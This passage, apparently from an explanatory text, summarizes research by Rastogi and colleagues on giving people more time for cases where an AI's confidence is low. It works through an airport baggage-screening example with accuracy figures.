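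The hard puzzles also looked much like the easy ones, so a working system would need some other sign of difficulty, such as the AI's own uncertainty. Changing the form of advice from puzzle to puzzle may also increase over-reliance. When there were no timers, people over-relied on early advice more if they saw it on only some puzzles than if they saw it on all of them. This difference disappeared with timers.

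### Giving more seconds to the doubtful cases

An airport that can't lengthen an officer's shift can still let her spend less time on some bags and more on others. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out how to divide the time. They started from the idea that the AI's advice acts as an anchor and that people need time to adjust away from it.

In a test of whether more time helps, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. They saw an AI's prediction alongside the student's details. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time whatever the limit.

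More time helped people catch errors, but the result doesn't show that anchoring was the reason. The ideal officer also catches more of the aid's mistakes with nine seconds than with four and a half, because she sees more.

Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving as much time as possible to cases where the AI has low confidence, and the minimum to the rest. They proved that this is the best way to divide the time if extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. The second condition may not hold, because a person with more time might catch a mistake the AI made with high confidence.

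Suppose the airport officer has 100 seconds for ten bags. The aid has high confidence on seven of them, where it is right 95% of the time, and low confidence on three, where it is right 60% of the time. Half of the bags hold a weapon. The officer makes the best use of the advice, and her d′ is 2.0 after nine seconds and grows with the square root of time. She can spend ten seconds on every bag, or four seconds on each high-confidence bag and 24 on each low-confidence one.

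| | 10 seconds each | 4 or 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, seven high-confidence bags | 6.73 | 6.66 |
| Correct, three low-confidence bags | 2.58 | 2.85 |
| Correct, all ten | 9.31 | 9.51 |
| Chance of catching a confident mistake | 37% | 6% |

The uneven split reduces her mistakes from 69 to 49 per hundred batches. She loses very little on the high-confidence bags, where the aid is nearly always right, and gains a lot on the three where its advice is barely better than a coin toss.

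If one of the seven high-confidence verdicts is wrong, she gets 8.90 bags right on average with either split. If two are wrong, she gets 8.27 right with equal time and 7.96 with the uneven split. The uneven split is therefore better only if the aid is right on more than about 86% of the bags it marks as high-confidence. The gain also depends on her d′ continuing to improve during a long look. If it stopped improving after ten seconds, the uneven split would give 9.23 correct bags, slightly fewer than equal time.

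Results with people were more modest. In a second experiment with 479 participants, Rastogi and colleagues gave one group 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for the rest. A second group had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. A third had 17.5 seconds for every case, and a fourth had 10 or 25 seconds at random. All four groups were right on 61% to 62% of cases. People working without the AI were also right on 62%, but they had 25 seconds for every case. The AI may therefore have saved 30% of the time, unless people working alone would have done as well in less than 25 seconds.

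The uneven split helped only where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. Participants who had the extra time and knew the reason for it were right on 43.8% of these cases, compared with 36% to 38% in the other three groups. The uneven split did not help participants who weren't told the reason for it, and they agreed with the AI less often on the high-confidence cases, at 84% compared with about 88% under the equal and random splits. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants came to distrust the AI because they always got the extra time on the cases where it was weakest. The design can't separate the effect of the confidence label from that of the extra time, because no group had the label without the uneven split.

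People who never saw the AI's advice were right on 61.8% of the same cases, in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. So participants who saw the advice were still drawn towards the AI's answer, even with 25 seconds and a warning that its confidence was low. When the AI's confidence is low, it may be better to let people answer before they see the advice, or to withhold it, though withholding it would also deprive them of advice that is correct.

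The cases that the AI got wrong with high confidence were also harder for people. Participants working alone, with 25 seconds, were right on only 29.8% of them, so the same cases seem to have misled both the AI and the participants. If so, giving more time to every high-confidence case would correct few of these errors. Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping a minimum time for each case because the AI's confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy.

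An airport could also check how often the aid is right about high-confidence bags by having staff open 100 of them, chosen at random, away from the belt. Staff would expect to find about five wrong verdicts if the aid is right 95% of the time, and about 14 if it is right 86% of the time, which is the break-even point. That difference is large enough to show whether officers can safely spend only four seconds on such bags.
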